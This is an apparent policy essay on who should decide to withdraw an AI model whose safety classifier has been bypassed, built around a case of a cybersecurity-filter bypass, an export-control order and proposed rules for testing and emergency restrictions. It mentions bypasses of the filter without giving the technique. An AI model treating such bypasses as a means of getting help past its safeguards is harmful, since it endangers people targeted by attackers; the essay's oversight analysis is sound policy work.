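*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compared 12 developers' safety frameworks, which are their published policies for managing severe risks from their models. Nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

The conditions for halting deployment mostly address missing safeguards rather than filters that fail after release. METR describes them as commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous abilities appear before the company has suitable safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. Such a commitment does not clearly establish whether, or how soon, a developer must withdraw a model whose filter passes its tests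 in March and fails in June. A developer could read the commitment as covering continued deployment, but without a numerical threshold and a deadline, it could also decide that the remaining safeguards were sufficient.

The promises have also become weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new framework that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

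There is a reasonable argument for that condition. If one developer stops and its rivals do not, the dangerous abilities reach the public anyway, and the most careful company loses influence. The argument is much weaker for a failing filter than for a pause in development. Attackers who could get help only from Fable 5 would lose that help if Anthropic restricted the model, whatever its rivals did. The exception is when rival models offer the same help, which the developer can test for.

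The index also found gaps in who makes the decision. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement. At both companies, the people responsible for revenue may therefore make the final decision on a withdrawal.

### The case for leaving withdrawal to developers

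A developer can change or restrict its own service within hours without having to convince anyone else, but it does not always do so. Anthropic dropped its hidden safeguard on Fable 5 within about a day of the first complaints. OpenAI, however, kept its text detector running for almost six months, although the figures it published on the first day already showed that most schools should not use it.

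The government also acted quickly in June, with the suspension coming about a day after Jassy's call. Ending it took 18 days, even though the tests needed to compare Fable 5 with weaker models were fairly simple. The record therefore gives more reason to worry that officials will be slow to lift an order than slow to issue one.

Developers also know more about their systems because they see the traffic, can inspect the filter and know what the other safeguards would stop. Officials who lack this knowledge may choose a crude remedy, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes the export order as a "blunt instrument" when a more precise one was needed. Yet Amazon found the bypass, and the UK institute had found a different one before the launch. The developer's knowledge is a good reason to let it design the repair, but a weaker reason to let it decide alone whether the repair works.

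The most serious argument against mandates is that they may discourage people from looking for faults or reporting them. Amazon reported a bypass, and its partner's most valuable product was unavailable for 18 days. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant bypasses, and the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls at its discretion, so every honest report carries some risk for the company.

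The fear that mandates will lead companies to hide faults is realistic. Magellan hid a fault in its blood lead tests for years while it was under a reporting duty and an authority had the power to recall its products. But removing that power would not have made Magellan more honest, and prosecutors could punish the company because the law treated concealment as an offense. An authority can reduce the incentive to hide faults by promising not to fine companies that report promptly, and by making the penalty for concealment much larger than the cost of a temporary restriction. It can't promise that a report will never lead to a withdrawal, since the reported fault may be dangerous.

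### The case for mandated withdrawal

A developer loses money when it withdraws a product. When officials asked Anthropic to take down Fable 5, its latest funding round had valued the company at $965 billion, and it had filed papers to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has strong reasons to judge a bypass to be minor. However, the record does not show that Anthropic always puts revenue first. It had kept its first Mythos model from the general public, and it accepted an overbroad biology filter on Fable 5. Its judgment in June may also have been correct, but an outsider can't tell a correct judgment from a convenient one without seeing the evidence.

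Customers press a developer to reduce false positives but not to look for misses, which is a second reason for outside control. This argument supports mandatory testing more directly than mandatory withdrawal, because an authority that cannot measure a filter's sensitivity will not know when to order its withdrawal. Two days before the order, Amodei himself called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

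When a classifier misses a harmful request, the people harmed are often not the developer's customers. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may have no contract to cancel and no way to demand a better filter, and it may never learn which model helped the attacker. Harm to outsiders is a common reason for regulation in other industries, and it is the strongest argument for mandating withdrawal here.

But a forced withdrawal can harm outsiders too. The June 12 order took Mythos 5 away from organizations that were using it to find weaknesses in critical systems. The security leaders who signed the open letter thought that restricting such tools would help attackers, who do not follow export rules, more than defenders. An authority has to count this loss when it decides whether to order a withdrawal, and there is no sign in the order's published terms that Commerce did.

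Without a mandate, a faulty model may stay in use. Many hospitals kept using the Epic sepsis model for years after researchers had published its faults, and nobody ordered Epic or the hospitals to stop. By contrast, the FDA's deadline for COVID-19 antibody tests took effect within weeks.

The Fable 5 case shows the opposite risk, that officials may use a broad power arbitrarily. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. These facts do not prove that the order was a punishment, and Sacks denied any connection. But without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the officials could show whether the order was fair.

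Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there was no interagency review, because this type of letter does not require one. Kessler added that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they do not cooperate with the government before release. The FDA's recall power has a similar effect on device makers, but they can read the standard they have to meet, while AI developers can only guess what will satisfy the officials in charge.

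### A power with limits

The two positions are closer than the events of June suggest. In an essay published that month and quoted by Rozenshtein, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model that independent assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how to limit that power. Under one workable arrangement, the developer would decide first, outsiders would check the decision, and an authority could step in under published rules.

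The developer would write its own performance claim and withdrawal criteria and file them before release. The authority could reject criteria that were too weak. Otherwise, a developer could promise to withdraw a filter only if its sensitivity fell below 20%, and keep a poor filter in use without breaking its own rules. For the gravest harms, such as help with biological weapons, the authority would set a minimum itself.

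Outside testers would then send each filter a secret set of requests several times a year, much as examiners send samples to medical laboratories. They would also have the right to test a reported bypass within a day. The authority should choose and pay these testers, using a fee from developers, because testers who depend on a developer for their next contract have a reason to be lenient. The authority also needs enough staff to collect evidence, or its legal power will have little effect. The FDA has skipped many of its recall checks because it lacked staff.

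The authority could order a restriction or withdrawal if tests confirm a breach of the filed criteria and the developer has missed its own deadline for acting. It could also do so in an emergency, when serious harm is likely before the ordinary process can finish. The limits in the table are suggestions, since no law sets them.

| Limit | Ordinary order | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Two independent tests show that the filter fails its criteria | One reproduced failure that could plausibly lead to serious harm |
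| Developer's time to respond | 5 working days | 24 hours, or less if an attack is under way |
| How long the order lasts | Until the filter passes a new test | 72 hours; up to 10 days if new tests support it |
| Published reasons | With the order | Within 5 days, leaving out the technique |
| Appeal | Decision within 10 working days | Decision within 3 working days |

An emergency order can rest on weaker evidence because it expires quickly. Suppose officials receive an alarming report of a classifier bypass and think there is a 30% chance that it is serious. A serious bypass would cause $100 million of harm a day. Suspending the model costs its users and developer $20 million a day, while restricting the affected topic costs $3 million a day and prevents 90% of the harm. Three days later, tests reduce the chance to 2%, so the restriction now prevents an expected $1.8 million of harm a day,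 which is less than it costs.

| Option | Expected cost per day at 30% | Expected cost per day at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model as it is | $30 million | $2 million |
| Restrict the topic | $6 million | $3.2 million |
| Suspend the model | $20 million | $20 million |

On the first day, restriction is better than suspension, and suspension is better than doing nothing. After the tests, it is best to leave the model in service while the developer repairs the filter. Continuing the suspension for another 15 days would cost $300 million and avoid $30 million of expected harm. With these figures, suspension would be the best option only if the expected harm exceeded $170 million a day, which could happen with biological weapons or if the restriction did not work.

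The authority should have to choose the least disruptive order that reduces the risk enough, and to state what will happen to the model if the filter goes out of service. It should also apply the same test to every developer. If three companies' models give attackers the same help, restricting only one achieves little, so the authority should act against all three or explain why one is different.

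This arrangement has weaknesses. Officials acting in bad faith could still find a pretext, but a court could compare their reasons with a written standard. Intelligence agencies may refuse to publish some of the evidence they provide, but a judge could review it in private. Small developers might not be able to afford the testing fee, so the rules should cover only models whose release depends on a filter. For a downloadable filter, the authority could only require the developer to stop distributing it and warn the public.

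The time limits matter as much as the power itself. The stop procedure in the Enhancing CLIA Act could take 180 days, which would be far too slow for a filter. The export order had the opposite fault, because it took effect at once and had no end date.

### How the Fable 5 case might have gone

Under such rules, Anthropic would have filed its criteria before June 9, stating which cybersecurity requests the filter had to stop and which fell within its safety margin. If a bypass reached only the margin, Anthropic would have had to fix it by a set date, but if it gave users access to the core of prohibited help, Anthropic would have had to restrict the model.

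| Stage | What happened | What the rules would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Amazon told Anthropic, and its chief executive told officials by phone | Amazon sends the same written evidence to Anthropic and the outside testers |
| First assessment | Anthropic and officials disagreed, with no shared standard | Within a day, testers reproduce the bypass and try it on weaker models and on more dangerous requests |
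| Order | Export controls on two models, with no end date | At most, a 72-hour restriction on some of Fable 5's security and coding work |
| Mythos 5 | Suspended for all users | Stays in service unless separate evidence justifies action |
| Repair | Anthropic negotiates with several agencies over what is good enough | The new filter must pass a test with limits on both kinds of error |
| End | The government lifts the controls but can reimpose them at its discretion | The order ends when the filter passes or the time limit expires |

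The early tests would have mattered most. If every weaker model could produce the same results, and the technique failed on more dangerous requests, the testers could have reported this by about June 15, and Fable 5 would probably have stayed in service while Anthropic retrained the filter. If the technique had worked on more dangerous requests, the authority would have had public grounds for a longer restriction, and Anthropic would have found it much harder to call the finding minor.

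A restriction broad enough to stop the bypass would also have sent many harmless coding requests to a weaker model, because the bypass resembled ordinary defensive work. The retrained filter had the same effect on a smaller scale. The restriction would have been a nuisance for programmers, but most other people could have kept using Fable 5 as before.

The rules would also have limited how many false positives the repair could add. In June Anthropic had to satisfy officials who wanted the bypass closed, and the published account mentions no maximum for false positives. A test that measured both false negatives and false positives might have led to a filter that blocked the technique slightly less often and interrupted programmers much less. Or it might have shown that no such filter was ready and that the extra false positives were worth accepting for a few months.

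Some of the dispute would have remained, because rules about filters could not have settled whether a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Officials with evidence of that might have used export law anyway. Criteria would not have removed the need for judgment either, since experts can disagree about whether a technique might lead to something worse. But Anthropic and the government would have argued that question over test results, and someone independent would have had to decide it by a set date.
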